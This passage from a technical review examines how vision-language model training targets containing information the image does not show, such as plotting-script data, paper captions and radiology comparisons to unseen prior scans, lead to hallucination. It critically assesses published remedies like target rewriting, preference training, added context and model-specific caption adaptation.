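Here `Z` is a grid of heights, and `paths` lists the points along each line. Niu and colleagues made their surfaces by smoothing random noise on grids with 16, 24 or 32 points a side, so the original script lists between 256 and 1,024 heights. To get the paths, they read the coordinates of the lines Matplotlib drew and removed points that barely affected the shape.

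They kept a pair of scripts only if the simplified lines closely matched the originals and no more than 3% of the pixels changed. If the lines did not match, they simplified less and tried again, up to six times.

The coordinates have four decimals, which is probably more than the image supports. In the published example, the plotting area is 504 pixels wide and covers 4 units, so one pixel covers about 0.008 units. A change of 1 in the fourth decimal is about an eightieth of a pixel, so even a target made only of visible lines can contain a few digits that can't be read from the image.

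Niu and colleagues built a second set of contour charts from formulas, where rewriting makes the script longer. One of their examples uses the surface

*f*(*x*, *y*) = 0.1 + 0.8*x*² + 1.2*y*² + 0.2*x*

with lines at heights 0.5 and 1.0. The original script states this in a few short lines of code, while the rewritten one lists nearly 40 pairs of coordinates.

Whether the formula is hidden is less clear. A reader who knew that the surface was a quadratic could recover the formula from two labelled lines. The line at 0.5 would determine *f* − 0.5 up to a constant multiplier, and the line at 1.0 would determine the multiplier. But the image doesn't show that the surface is a quadratic, and other surfaces pass through the same two lines. Niu and colleagues used the same three families of formulas in training and testing, so a model could learn those families and use them to narrow down the formula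 further than the image alone allows. Those families might not fit charts from other sources.

### Checking the rewritten scripts

Under 1% of the scripts that DeepSeek-V4 rewrote failed to run, and Niu and colleagues discarded them. They compared the images from the remaining scripts with the original images. About a quarter of the boxplots, a seventh of the histograms and most of the pie charts differed by at least one pixel. However, most scored highly on structural similarity, which compares the patterns in small patches of two images.

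To find the causes, they examined 500 non-identical cases of each chart type by hand. Most of the differences were small shifts from rounding and from converting raw values. For example, the rewriting instructions convert the pie chart values [12, 54, 23] to 13.5%, 60.7% and 25.8%, while the exact shares are 13.48%, 60.67% and 25.84%. On a pie with a 150-pixel radius, this rounding moves the boundaries by at most 0.4 pixels, which can change the colour of some edge pixels without a noticeable difference.

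Rounding matters more for histograms with a logarithmic axis, where a tiny change to a short bar can be easy to see. In boxplots, rounding sometimes moved the edges of the notches slightly. Some mistakes were unrelated to the numbers, such as a colour setting that DeepSeek-V4 carried over incorrectly.

Some boxplot scripts drew random samples without a fixed seed, so running the original again gives a different picture. A mismatch for these scripts therefore does not mean that the rewrite is wrong. The recorded statistics must come from the same run as the training image, or the new target will contradict the image.

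The worked examples in the rewriting instructions contain errors. In one, a histogram of eight evenly spaced samples should have four bars with a density of 0.357, but the example gives 0.125. These errors should do no harm if DeepSeek-V4 copied the numbers computed for each chart, as the instructions require.

Comparing images tests only the first of the two conditions. A script that kept all its raw samples alongside the new statistics would draw the right picture and pass. The instructions therefore require DeepSeek-V4 to remove the raw data, and for histograms they also forbid keeping spare copies. But the boxplot instructions make an exception for samples in a table whose columns must stay the same length. If replacing the samples would break the table, DeepSeek-V4 is to leave the table unchanged and add the statistics separately. The resulting target can still contain raw samples that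 the plot no longer uses, and training would still reward the vision-language model for inventing them.

### Editing a chart without its original samples

One practical objection is that people often want the code to change the chart. With a rewritten script, they can easily change colours, labels, layout or the stated values. But they can't remove one measurement from a boxplot and see how the median moves, or redraw a histogram with narrower bins, because the script contains no samples.

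Niu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest generating placeholder samples after the model has finished. The model still outputs only visible quantities, and a fixed program then builds data that produce the same picture. They present this as an optional extension, with examples, but did not test it in a training experiment.

For a boxplot with *L* low outliers and *U* high outliers, the program sets *k* to one more than the larger of *L* and *U*. It then writes 4*k* + 1 samples in order:

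- the *L* low outliers
- *k* − *L* copies of the lower whisker end
- *k* copies of the first quartile
- *k* copies of the median
- *k* − *U* copies of the third quartile
- one copy of the upper whisker end
- the *U* high outliers

The samples at zero-based positions *k*, 2*k* and 3*k* are the first quartile, the median and the third quartile. Mean markers and notches would need extra steps.

If the boxplot has no outliers, *k* is 1 and the program writes five samples. For the boxplot used throughout these examples, it writes [1, 2, 3, 4, 5]. This matches one of the two original datasets, but the program writes the same list when the original data are [1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 4, 5]. The placeholders give a standard error of the mean of 0.71, while the nine original samples give 0.44.

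For a histogram, the program replaces the original samples with placeholders spaced evenly within each bin. Two samples between 0 and 10 become 2.5 and 7.5, and one between 10 and 20 becomes 15. The redrawn bars are correct with the same bins, but different bins would show the placeholders' spacing instead of the original data. For example, if the original samples were 1, 4 and 12, bins 5 units wide would have counts of 2, 0, 1 and 0, but the placeholders give 1, 1, 0 and 1.

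For contour charts, the program fills in the surface between the lines. Suppose a point lies between an inner line at height *a* and an outer line at height *b*, at distances *d*₁ and *d*₂ from them. Its height is then

*Z* = *a* + (*b* − *a*) × *d*₁/(*d*₁ + *d*₂)

which is halfway between *a* and *b* when the distances are equal. This works only for closed lines nested inside one another, with heights that increase outwards. If a user adds another contour line, its position comes from the formula and says nothing new about the original surface.

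The placeholder data are useful for editing, but they are as unsupported by the image as samples that a model invents. Niu and colleagues say that the programs do not recover the original data. The generated code has to include that warning too, because people copy code without the paper that explains it. In their boxplot example, the list is named `samples`, so a reader could easily mistake its values for measurements. A name such as `placeholder_samples` and a comment would prevent this. A fixed program writes the list, so it can add both every time.

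### Supplying the missing data instead

Someone who has the original data can avoid the problem by giving it to the model. *RealChart2Code* (2026), a benchmark for chart-to-code generation, treats this as a separate task. In its replication task, the model gets only the chart image, so it can only guess the raw values. In its reproduction task, the model also gets the raw values, so the input supports a script that contains them.

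Dataset builders can also add the missing values to the image. In *Breaking the SFT Plateau* (2025), the instructions for generating charts require the actual values to appear on pie charts, ring charts and treemaps, which show each value as a share of the whole. The original script can then serve as the target without rewriting.

Printing the values on a chart works well when there are only a few, but printing forty samples beside every box in a boxplot would make the chart unreadable. It also does not help with existing charts that lack printed values. A model trained only on pie charts with printed values has not seen what to write when a user's pie chart has none, and may make values up. Rewritten targets give it examples for that case.

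### Chart types that still need a method

Niu and colleagues have not yet worked out rewrites for violin plots, density plots, two-dimensional histograms or hexbin charts. Violin and density plots usually show a smooth curve that the plotting library estimates from the samples. A script could list points along the curve, much as the contour scripts do. Two-dimensional histograms and hexbin charts, which use hexagonal cells, usually show the number of points in each cell by colour, so a script could state the cells and their counts. But the model would have to match each colour to a scale, and if the chart has no scale, the image does not show the counts.

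## Captions and reports written with information the model is not given

Like the author of a plotting script, people who write captions and reports can know more than the image shows. Someone who captions a figure for a research paper has run the experiment and written the text around the figure. A radiologist reporting on a chest X-ray usually has the patient's earlier scans and a note explaining why a doctor ordered the new one. Dataset builders then pair the caption or report with a single image, and a vision-language model learns to produce the whole text from that image.

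The information an image does not show is mostly numbers in a plotting script, but in a caption or report it consists of statements, such as an explanation of why a figure has no error bars or a remark that a heart is no larger than it was in March. Training treats these statements the same way as the numbers, so the model learns how often they occur and their usual content.

People who build captioning datasets have known about this for years. Conceptual Captions, a dataset that Google researchers released in 2018, takes its captions from the descriptions that web pages attach to their pictures. Those descriptions are full of names that a picture seldom settles. The researchers replaced them with general nouns, so that an actor's name became "actor". The new captions contain less information, but a model has a fair chance of finding it in the picture. (A caption can also mention details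 that are in the picture but too fine for a particular model to make out, which is a separate problem.)

### Chart captions taken from research papers

Chart captions in research papers can also include information that the chart does not show. *ChartCap* (Lim, Ahn and Kim, 2025) gives the example of a line chart from a paper on RNA design, whose original caption mentions missing error bars and several parameters that nobody could infer from the chart. Such captions tend to leave out what the chart does show, because authors expect readers to look at it.

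Lim and colleagues collected 3.1 million images from four existing datasets and replaced the captions with new ones, which AI models wrote from the image alone. The work has four stages:

1. InternVL2.5-8B, an open vision-language model, discards diagrams, photographs and images containing several charts. This leaves 1.2 million.
2. GPT-4o identifies the type of chart and copies its title. Charts outside nine common types drop out, leaving 577,000.
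3. GPT-4o describes broad patterns such as trends, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet reads exact values such as the highest and lowest points. Both follow a checklist for that type of chart.
4. GPT-4o mini turns the notes into sentences, with instructions to add nothing.

The third stage uses two models because GPT-4o read values badly. In a trial on 100 charts, the model got 68% of the fine readings right, compared with 94% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

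If a chart lacks an item on the checklist, the models write "not specified", and the finished caption repeats this. One published example ends by saying that the chart has no title or labels. Unlike plotting scripts, these captions give a model trained on them examples of saying that something is missing, though only for checklist items.

The finished dataset has 565,000 pairs, of which 509,000 are for training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote plotting code from each test-set caption alone, and a person checked the caption by comparing the redrawn chart with the original. This took about 6 seconds per caption, while reading a caption against its chart took about 145. Of 68,000 captions, 56,000 passed. In a trial on 100 captions, the method accepted no wrong ones and rejected about a tenth of the good ones.

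Redrawing a chart from its caption catches captions that contradict the chart or leave out too much, but it is much less effective at catching unsupported additions. If someone adds to an accurate caption that each point averages a thousand simulations, the redrawn chart may look the same. ChartCap is protected against such additions mainly because Lim and colleagues produced its captions with models that had no access to the surrounding paper.

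### Longer captions and higher scores

Lim and colleagues also use redrawing to score captioning models. A language model turns each caption into code, and the code draws a chart. An image encoder, which represents a picture as a list of numbers, then measures how similar the new chart *Î* is to the original *I*. Their Visual Consistency Score is the average over *N* charts:

score = (1/*N*) × Σ Sim(*I*ᵢ, *Î*ᵢ)

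A perfect match scores 1. A second score, from 0 to 1, measures how well the text in the two charts agrees. They fine-tuned Phi-3.5-Vision, a small open model, on three sets of captions and tested it on charts from ChartCap. The scores below come from SigLIP2-Large, one of the three encoders they used.

| Captions used for fine-tuning | Training pairs | Visual consistency | Text agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
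| None | – | 0.8433 | 0.4875 |
| Original captions | 250,000 | 0.7782 | 0.1438 |
| ChartSumm, an earlier dataset | under 84,000 | 0.8002 | 0.2042 |
| ChartCap | 509,000 | 0.8933 | 0.5179 |

Fine-tuning the model on a quarter of a million real captions made it worse than not fine-tuning it. This would make sense if the captions taught it to write things the chart doesn't show, but there are other explanations.

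Caption length is the most obvious difference between the datasets. ChartCap's captions average 231 words, while those in the four other datasets of real charts that Lim and colleagues measured average between 35 and 62. A model trained on short captions will write short captions, and forty words seldom contain enough information to redraw a chart, even if they are all correct. For example, Lim and colleagues class VisText, a dataset of synthetic charts, as free of extraneous information, yet its human-written captions score 0.9172, while those of the model trained on ChartCap score 0.9443 on the same charts. The human captions simplify, for instance by mentioning only that values rise.

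When a caption lacks detail, the language model that writes the redrawing code may also make up data. Lim and colleagues found this in 4% of the 100 captions they examined from the model trained on original captions, so the score depends partly on invented data.

The amount of training also differed. Training made one pass over each dataset, so the model trained on ChartCap had about twice as many updates as the one trained on original captions. This could explain some of the gap between those two models, but not why the model trained on original captions did worse than before training. A change in caption length could explain that.

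Human ratings measure hallucination more directly. Lim and colleagues showed three crowd workers pairs of captions for 100 charts and asked which caption had fewer hallucinations. The workers preferred captions from the model trained on ChartCap to those from the original Phi-3.5-Vision and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But they often disagreed with one another, and their agreement was 0.27 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.

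The most relevant ratings compare the model trained on ChartCap with the one trained on ChartSumm, whose captions Lim and colleagues say contain extraneous information. The workers agreed strongly (0.91) about which caption was more informative but only weakly (0.24) about which contained fewer hallucinations. Training on ChartCap clearly produces fuller captions, but the evidence that it reduces hallucination is weaker. A better test would use captions of equal length for the same charts, differing only in whether they include unsupported statements.

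### Comparisons with scans the model never received

Radiologists routinely compare a new X-ray with an old one and write that an effusion (fluid around the lung) has shrunk or that the heart is unchanged, but a single image can't show whether anything changed. Because radiologists use a small vocabulary for comparisons, researchers can find most of them with a word search, far more easily than they can find invented numbers.

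The reports also provide a natural experiment. Doctors wrote them for other doctors and included comparisons in only some of them. Researchers can remove those comparisons and retrain the same model on the same images.

Most of this research uses MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of 377,110 chest X-rays with their reports. Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar (2022), in *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors*, searched the reports for 18 keywords and their variants. They found at least one in 173,822 reports, or 76.3%. ("Priors" is the radiologists' word for earlier exams.)

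This is an overcount. The most common keyword, "change", appears in 46.2% of the reports, but "degenerative changes in the spine" describes the spine as it is now. "Increased" can likewise mean more than normal rather than more than last time. "Unchanged" is less ambiguous and appears in 28.5% of reports. The share that really contains a comparison probably lies between the two figures.

Models trained on these reports also refer to earlier exams they were not given. Quigley, Chauhan and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation*, trained a model called RadTex to write a report from an X-ray, without any patient history. 43.0% of its reports referred to an earlier exam. Some X-rays do show signs of a patient's history, such as wires left by heart surgery, so a model could sometimes correctly infer that earlier scans exist, but not what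 they showed.

Quigley and colleagues then deleted the sentences containing such references from the training reports and retrained the model from scratch. The invented references fell by 99.8%, so roughly one report in a thousand would still contain one. The model's clinical F1 score, which measures how well the conditions named in the generated reports match those in the radiologists' reports, also fell by 4.0%.

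Deleting sentences probably causes much of that harm, because a sentence that makes a comparison often reports a visible finding too. One MIMIC-CXR report describes more cloudiness at the base of the right lung than in the earlier X-ray, consistent with pneumonia. Deleting that sentence would also remove the pneumonia from the report.

Deleting the comparison sentences also improved image classification. Quigley and colleagues froze the part of the model that processes images and trained a simple classifier on its output to detect nine conditions. The classifier's AUC was 79.3% when the model had been trained without the comparison sentences and 78.7% when it had been trained with them. AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. The difference is small, but it is several times the variation between repeated runs, and both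 versions of the model were trained on the same X-rays. This suggests that training on statements the image doesn't support can slightly harm how a model reads what is visible, which the theory allows but doesn't require.

The 99.8% figure makes the result look better than it is. Quigley and colleagues chose which sentences to delete and counted the remaining references with the same word search, which they describe as a search for "prior" and "compar". That search would miss comparisons worded as "stable" or "unchanged", and the paper's sample of the final model's output describes part of the chest as "stable in appearance". The word "stable" occurs in 19.0% of MIMIC-CXR reports, so many comparisons must have stayed in the training data. The model stopped writing the phrases that were removed from its targets but kept writing some of the ones that remained.

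### Why "heart size is stable" needs rewriting

Editors can delete some comparisons entirely, such as "no change from prior image", which contains only a comparison. "Heart size is stable" also refers to something the X-ray shows, the size of the heart. If an editor deletes that sentence, the target no longer includes heart size, and the model learns to omit it for similar patients. To match the image, the editor has to replace the sentence with one that states the current size.

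Ramesh and colleagues had a radiologist and two medical students edit their test reports. The editors could remove "no interval change from prior CT", but they had to replace "heart size is stable" with a description such as "heart size is abnormal".

The original sentence doesn't establish whether the heart is normal or enlarged, since either can be stable. An editor has to check the rest of the report or the X-ray. Rewriting a boxplot script is easier because running the script gives the median and quartiles. A radiology report has no such program, and an editor who wrote "heart size is normal" from the sentence alone would add a new invented detail to the training target.

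Human editing is too slow for a whole dataset, so Ramesh and colleagues built two automatic editors. In the first, a classifier flagged sentences that seemed to mention an earlier exam, and GPT-3 rewrote them. They used the classifier to save money, since they estimated that running GPT-3 would cost $92,000 on every sentence and $16,560 on the flagged ones. The second editor labelled each word "keep" or "remove", so it could only delete words.

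The deleting editor matched human edits better, with an F1 score of 0.84 out of 1 against 0.56, and was cheaper, so Ramesh and colleagues applied it to all 226,759 reports. Both scores come from a small sample, because the team had only 103 hand-edited reports to split between training and testing.

Deletion left fragments such as "The cardiomediastinal and hilar contours.", where the missing words were "are unchanged". It also left 82,074 of the 259,376 keywords in place (a 68% reduction), though some of these are harmless uses of words like "change".

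Ramesh and colleagues then retrained a report generator on the edited reports. Its output matched the expert-edited test reports slightly better than before, with its best BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning, rising from 0.2292 to 0.2351. This generator assembles its reports from existing text, so editing that text directly limits what it can output. A model that writes freely has no such limit and has to be trained to stop making the kind of statements the editing removed.

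### Training a model to prefer the edited report

One way to stop a model from inventing comparisons with earlier exams is to train it on pairs of reports. In *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation*, Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues (2024) started with a model they had trained on MIMIC-CXR that often invented such comparisons. They selected 20,000 training reports containing the string "compar" and had GPT-4 edit them line by line. GPT-4 kept lines without a comparison and rewrote lines that combined a comparison with a present finding, so that "Consolidation has worsened" became "Consolidation is present". It was told to mark lines with no information about the present for deletion, and the instructions gave "Heart size is stable" as an example.

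After removing faulty cases they had 19,806 pairs, each with an original and an edited report for the same X-ray. Direct preference optimisation trains a model to favour one answer in a pair over the other. Let *x* be the image and prompt, *y*⁺ the edited report and *y*⁻ the original. Let *π* be the probability under the model in training and *π*₀ the probability under the starting model. The loss is

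−ln σ( *β* × [ ln(*π*(*y*⁺|*x*)/*π*₀(*y*⁺|*x*)) − ln(*π*(*y*⁻|*x*)/*π*₀(*y*⁻|*x*)) ] )

Here σ(*u*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*u*)), and *β* is a constant that Banerjee and colleagues set to 0.1. Before training, both ratios are 1, so the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the edited report and halves that of the original, the loss falls to about 0.63. The loss in ordinary fine-tuning on the edited reports depends only on *π*(*y*⁺|*x*), whereas this loss also falls when the original becomes less likely.

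The two reports share many lines. Banerjee and colleagues were concerned that training against the original would also discourage its correct lines, so they multiplied the log-probabilities of the shared lines by a weight *γ*. With *γ* = 1 every line counts fully, and with *γ* = 0 only the lines that differ count.

They tested five models on 1,383 studies. The two middle columns below come from a search for 43 word fragments. For the last column, a radiologist and a radiology resident read the reports on 33 of the studies and looked for errors likely to affect a patient's treatment, without knowing which model had written each report.

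| Training | Lines citing an earlier exam, per report | Reports citing one | Reports with a major error, of 33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.34 | 51.6% | 21 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on edited reports | 1.28 | 56.0% | 20 |
| Preference, *γ* = 1 | 0.42 | 27.4% | 21 |
| Preference, *γ* = 0.5 | 0.28 | 20.9% | 28 |
| Preference, *γ* = 0 | 0.39 | 25.2% | 23 |

Preference training cut the number of lines citing an earlier exam by a factor of between 3.2 and 4.8. The largest cut came with more major errors, though 33 studies are too few to be sure of the size of that effect. A fifth of the best model's reports still cited an earlier exam. The word search overcounts somewhat. In the sample that the experts read, it found 0.76 such lines per report, while the experts found 0.63.

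Scoring against the unedited test reports understates the benefit of preference training, because a model that invents "unchanged" will sometimes match a radiologist who wrote it. Banerjee and colleagues therefore scored every model against both the original and the edited test reports. On RadCliQ, an error score designed to reflect radiologists' judgements, the model with *γ* = 1 beat the starting model by 0.06 against the original reports and by 0.09 against the edited ones. Only the second difference was statistically significant.

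The second row of the table shows the effect of changing only the targets. Ordinary fine-tuning on the edited reports made the model more accurate on RadCliQ but hardly changed how often it invented comparisons. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that better data alone is not enough and that the preference loss is necessary.

Their counts suggest a different reading, because GPT-4 removed only about 60% of the references. The original reports had 58,512 lines with a reference, or almost three per report, because they had selected reports that contained comparisons. After editing, 23,169 remained, or 1.17 per report. The fine-tuned model wrote 1.28 per report, close to the rate in its targets, as one would expect from training with cross-entropy. The experiment therefore tested partly cleaned targets and does not show what fully cleaned ones would do.

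Preference training can do better with the same imperfect edits because it learns from the difference between two reports. GPT-4 missed many comparisons, but the changes it did make nearly always went in the same direction.

Two other details complicate the comparison with RadTex. Quigley and colleagues retrained from scratch, while Banerjee and colleagues started with a model that had already learned from the unedited reports. Banerjee and colleagues also included the report's "comparison" section in the prompt when there was one. That section identifies the earlier exam but does not give the model its images. So for some patients the model had good reason to mention an earlier exam but no support for the change it claimed to see, and a word search can't distinguish the mention from the claim.

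### Giving the model the earlier scan

Another approach is to add the missing information to the input rather than remove comparisons from the target. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context*, using reports from MIMIC-CXR and a second collection, CheXpert Plus. Where the records allowed, they gave the model several views of the chest, the reason for the exam, the imaging technique, and up to two of the patient's most recent earlier studies with their reports.

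If the model is also given the patient's history *h*, it can work out a comparison. The part of the loss that training can't remove then changes from *H*(*z* | *I*, *o*) to *H*(*z* | *I*, *o*, *h*). Extra information never raises entropy on average, and it lowers entropy a good deal when *z* is a statement about change and *h* contains the earlier scan.

Kang and colleagues tested whether this training still helps when the history is missing. They fine-tuned MedGemma-4B, an open medical model, once with single images only and once with the full context. Then they gave both versions single images without context and searched the detailed findings and the impression (a short conclusion) of each report for 33 words and phrases such as "unchanged" and "from prior".

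| Part of the report | Reports tested | Trained without context | Trained with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings | 2,668 | 22.9% | 10.7% |
| Impression | 3,955 | 43.8% | 25.8% |

The model trained with histories wrote fewer comparisons when it was given no history. A likely reason is that its training data included patients with and without earlier studies, and the prompts differed between the two groups. Comparisons tended to appear in the targets when the input included a history, so the model could learn when to write them. A model trained on single images has little information about which patients have a history, so it writes comparisons for both groups.

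A quarter of the impressions still contained one of the listed words. Some of these are false alarms, since the list includes "new", "recent" and "developing". The training data probably also has a gap, because radiologists sometimes compare an X-ray with a CT scan or with images from another hospital, which the dataset doesn't contain. One of Kang and colleagues' example inputs lists the comparison only as "Prior imaging at an unspecified time". For such a patient, the model's input doesn't fully determine the target, even though it includes everything on file.

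The extra input didn't make the reports less accurate overall. On the main test set for impressions, the model trained and tested without context had an F1 score for clinical content of 52.7 out of 100. The score was 51.6 with context only in training, 52.6 with context only in testing, and 57.1 with context in both. So a hospital can't expect much benefit from giving old scans to a model that wasn't trained with them.

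The word search covers only the tests without context. A model given an earlier scan can still misread the images, so "unchanged" may be true or false, and someone has to compare the two images to find out.

### Choosing between the two remedies

The right remedy depends mainly on what the model will receive in use. A patient's first X-ray has no earlier image to compare it with, so a target containing a comparison is wrong however good the model is. But when a patient has a long history of X-rays, removing every comparison would discard information doctors need, because whether a shadow on the lung has grown can matter as much as its current size.

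Editing the targets happens once, before training, but both large-scale attempts at careful editing left about a third or more of the references in place. If the model is given extra input instead, someone has to collect it and the model has to process it on every run. Kang and colleagues could fit only two or three images per patient, depending on the model. One of their three models, CheXagent-3B, failed to train on impressions with the full context, so for that task they gave it only the reason for the exam.

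The published reductions don't show which remedy works better, because each group used different search terms and started from a different model with a different rate of hallucination. Quigley and colleagues describe a search for two word stems, Banerjee and colleagues used 43 fragments, and Kang and colleagues used 33 terms.

A developer could use both approaches by making two targets from the same report. The target would keep the statement that the effusion has shrunk when the input includes the earlier scan, and would otherwise only describe the effusion as small. This would remove the comparisons that Kang and colleagues left in the targets for patients whose earlier scans were missing. None of the four radiology studies tried this combination.

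Chart captions allow the same choice. A model given both a figure and the paragraph discussing it could learn from the original caption, if that paragraph explains the missing error bars. *RealChart2Code* does something similar for plotting scripts when it supplies the raw data. ChartCap's captions suit a model that receives only the chart.

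## Targets that exceed what the model can see or knows

A person looking at a photograph may be able to count three boats near the horizon. If a vision-language model shrinks the photograph before processing it, the boats may blur into one grey smudge. The caption "three boats" is still correct for the photograph, but the model can't determine this training target from its input, because two or four boats would produce the same smudge.

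Let *o* be the number of boats in an image *I*, and let *e*(*I*) be what the model extracts from the image. The image determines *o*, so *H*(*o* | *I*) is zero, but the model predicts from *e*(*I*), so its average loss can't fall below *H*(*o* | *e*(*I*)). Suppose the model extracts only a smudge, and such smudges turn out to be two boats half the time, three boats 30% of the time and four boats 20% of the time. The floor is then about 1.03 nats. If we sample answers from a model that reaches it, every answer gives a specific number, and 38% are right.

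The number of boats can be determined from the image, unlike the missing total of a pie chart. A larger input image, or training that improves how the model processes images, could lower the floor to zero.

### Objects too small for the model to find

*HallE-Control* (Zhai, Yang and colleagues, 2023) investigated why detailed captions mention objects that aren't in the picture. It mainly studied LLaVA, an early open model in which a vision encoder turns the image into lists of numbers and a language model writes text from them. The models captioned 100 photographs, and GPT-4 compared the objects in each caption with a list of what the photograph contained.

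They fine-tuned LLaVA on three datasets of different sizes:

| Training examples | Captions with an invented object | Share of mentioned objects that are invented | Objects per caption | Words per caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | 72% | 19.7% | 9.2 | 92 |
| 158,000 | 82% | 25.3% | 9.3 | 110 |
| 2.4 million | 87% | 23.3% | 18.1 | 297 |

(The published table has the headings of the two invention columns the other way round, apparently by mistake, since the same figures appear in the opposite order elsewhere in the paper.)

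Zhai and colleagues conclude that more data increased hallucination. Their caption results for 80,000 and 158,000 examples support this, because the number of objects per caption barely changed between the two. The result for the largest dataset is harder to interpret, because the model's captions were nearly three times as long and the share of invented objects fell slightly. On yes/no questions about whether an object is present, however, the model trained on 158,000 examples did better than the one trained on 80,000.

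Zhai and colleagues found that GPT-4 had written the training captions from human annotators' lists of objects, with instructions to include every object. GPT-4 had not added any objects, but the lists included some so small or well hidden that people had trouble finding them in the picture. The researchers suspected that the vision encoder missed them too. If so, the model can't connect an object's name to anything in the image, so it connects the name to other words instead and learns, for example, to guess that a street scene has a traffic light.

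If that is right, sharper input images should reduce hallucination. The share of invented objects did fall, from 21.7% with images 112 pixels a side to 19.3% at 224 pixels and 16.0% at 336, while the captions stayed about the same length. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Plausible May Not Be Faithful*, had already found a similar effect with two encoders of almost equal size. The share of captions containing an invented object was 17.9% with the encoder that cut the image into 32-pixel patches and 14.7% with the one that used 16-pixel patches.

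These results fit the guessing explanation but don't establish it. Higher resolution also helps a model read the test photographs, whether or not its training captions led it to guess. Separating the two effects would require changing the captions while keeping the resolution fixed.

Zhai and colleagues ran an object detector over the training images and put square brackets around every object in the captions that the detector missed. After fine-tuning on these captions, LLaVA put brackets around some objects in its own captions. Of the bracketed objects, 63.9% were invented, compared with 17.1% of the rest. The model therefore had some information about which objects it was guessing.

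The paper reports that the brackets cut hallucination by 44%, from 25.3% to 14.0%. The 14.0% seems to count bracketed objects as mentioned but never as errors. Each caption had about 7.6 plain objects, of which 17.1% were invented, and 1.7 bracketed ones, of which 63.9% were invented. That gives about 2.4 invented objects out of 9.3, so the model invented objects at about the same rate as before but bracketed nearly half of them.

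In another experiment, they had GPT-4 write captions using only the objects the detector had found. They used these, together with ordinary captions, to train a small added layer that works like a dial. With the dial set to "only what is visible", 20.9% of the objects were invented, down from 25.3%, and the captions covered as many of the real objects as before. This improvement is smaller than the paper's headline figure, but it comes from the model inventing fewer objects rather than from labels.

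### Captions rewritten for one model

A detector is only a stand-in for what a particular vision-language model can see. Yanuka, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Visual Gap*, tested the model itself. They call their method KnowAda, and it works on long captions:

1. A language model reads a caption and writes questions that the caption answers, such as how many limousines are parked under a monorail track.
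2. The vision-language model answers each question from the image several times.
3. A language model checks the answers against the caption. The question's difficulty is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all answers.
4. If the difficulty is above a chosen threshold, Google's Gemini removes the detail from the caption or makes it vaguer.

In their example, the model counts the limousines correctly four times in ten, for a difficulty of 0.6, and recognises the monorail six times in ten, for a difficulty of 0.4. A threshold of 0.5 keeps the monorail and drops the count. The main experiments used a strict threshold of 0.2, which would drop both. In one rewritten caption, "three limousines" became "vehicles" and "the Sahara hotel" became "a hotel".

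The captions come from DOCCI, a collection of photographs with detailed human-written descriptions. Yanuka and colleagues also made a synthetic set by having Gemini describe the same photographs. After fine-tuning, they split each model's captions into single statements, and three people compared each statement with the image.

| Model | Training captions | False statements | True details covered | Words |
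|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | Human | 33.4% | 48.1% | 109 |
| LLaVA-7B | Human, adapted | 17.1% | 31.8% | 55 |
| LLaVA-7B | Synthetic | 19.3% | 65.3% | 79 |
| LLaVA-7B | Synthetic, adapted | 15.8% | 47.4% | 54 |
| PaliGemma | Human | 20.4% | 43.2% | 62 |
| PaliGemma | Human, adapted | 18.3% | 38.9% | 65 |

For LLaVA-7B and human captions, the rate of false statements fell by half, and the captions contained a third fewer true details. The raters saw captions for only 20 images per model, so the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance.

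PaliGemma's results suggest that caption length affects accuracy a good deal. Its captions did not get shorter after adaptation, and its rate of false statements fell by only two percentage points. Shorter captions may be more accurate simply because they mention only the most obvious things in the image.

Yanuka and colleagues compared KnowAda with two simpler ways of shortening the training captions. One was to delete whole sentences, and the other was to ask Gemini to remove difficult details without telling it what the model being trained could see. In their plot of accuracy against coverage, KnowAda is ahead of both at every setting.

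KnowAda's advantage is much smaller in a stricter comparison, against the same procedure with details removed at random instead of the ones the model had got wrong. Both versions produced captions of 55 words. By the automatic scores, 34.7% of statements were false after random removal and 33.7% after KnowAda, compared with 47.2% for LLaVA-7B trained on the original human captions. Random removal therefore achieved more than nine-tenths of KnowAda's reduction.

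The strict threshold may partly explain this. Each caption produced about twelve questions, and LLaVA-7B failed about six, so removing half the details at random would also remove about half of those the model couldn't see. A looser threshold would single out fewer details and might show a bigger difference. The experiment shows that asking for less detail reduces false statements, but it gives only weak evidence that the choice of details to remove matters.

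KnowAda also doesn't check whether the image contains the answer. If most pie charts in a dataset have a total of 100, a model that always says 100 will answer most questions about totals correctly, so KnowAda will keep the totals in the captions even when the charts don't show them. A developer needs to check separately whether the image shows such details.

### The dispute over the vision encoder

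Zhai and colleagues blame the vision encoder, as did Yufang Liu and colleagues in 2024. Liu's group tested CLIP, a widely used pair of encoders that gives matching images and texts similar lists of numbers. Only one caption for each image was free of hallucinated objects, and CLIP's choice was the caption whose numbers were most similar to the image's. It usually chose a wrong one.

Oh and Hwang (2025), in *Vision-Encoders (Already) Know What They See*, argue that the encoder had the information and that the scoring method wasted it. They kept CLIP as it was and scored each noun separately as well as the whole sentence *s*. For a caption with *N* nouns *n*₁ to *n*_N, the new score is

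[CLIPScore(*s*) + Σ CLIPScore(*n*ᵢ)] / (*N* + 1)

A caption that adds a chair to a street scene now gets a low score for "chair", which lowers its average. On COCO, a standard photograph collection, accuracy rose from 22.6% to 62.2% without further training. The numbers CLIP computes for an image must therefore have already contained much of what it needed to reject the false captions.

That leaves more than a third of the captions wrong. CLIP reached 84% after training on the task. The test measures whether whole objects are present, so an encoder that can tell there is no chair in the street may still be unable to count limousines.

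Oh and Hwang also used their score to filter the data for an early stage of LLaVA's training, in which the encoder and the language model stay fixed. The best model trained on filtered data answered 55.5% of yes/no questions about objects correctly, compared with 50.6% without filtering. Guessing would get about 50%, and the other models trained on filtered data scored between 50.1% and 51.8%, so these results are little evidence that filtering helps. They did not have the computing power to test the fine-tuning stage, which would use captions like DOCCI's.

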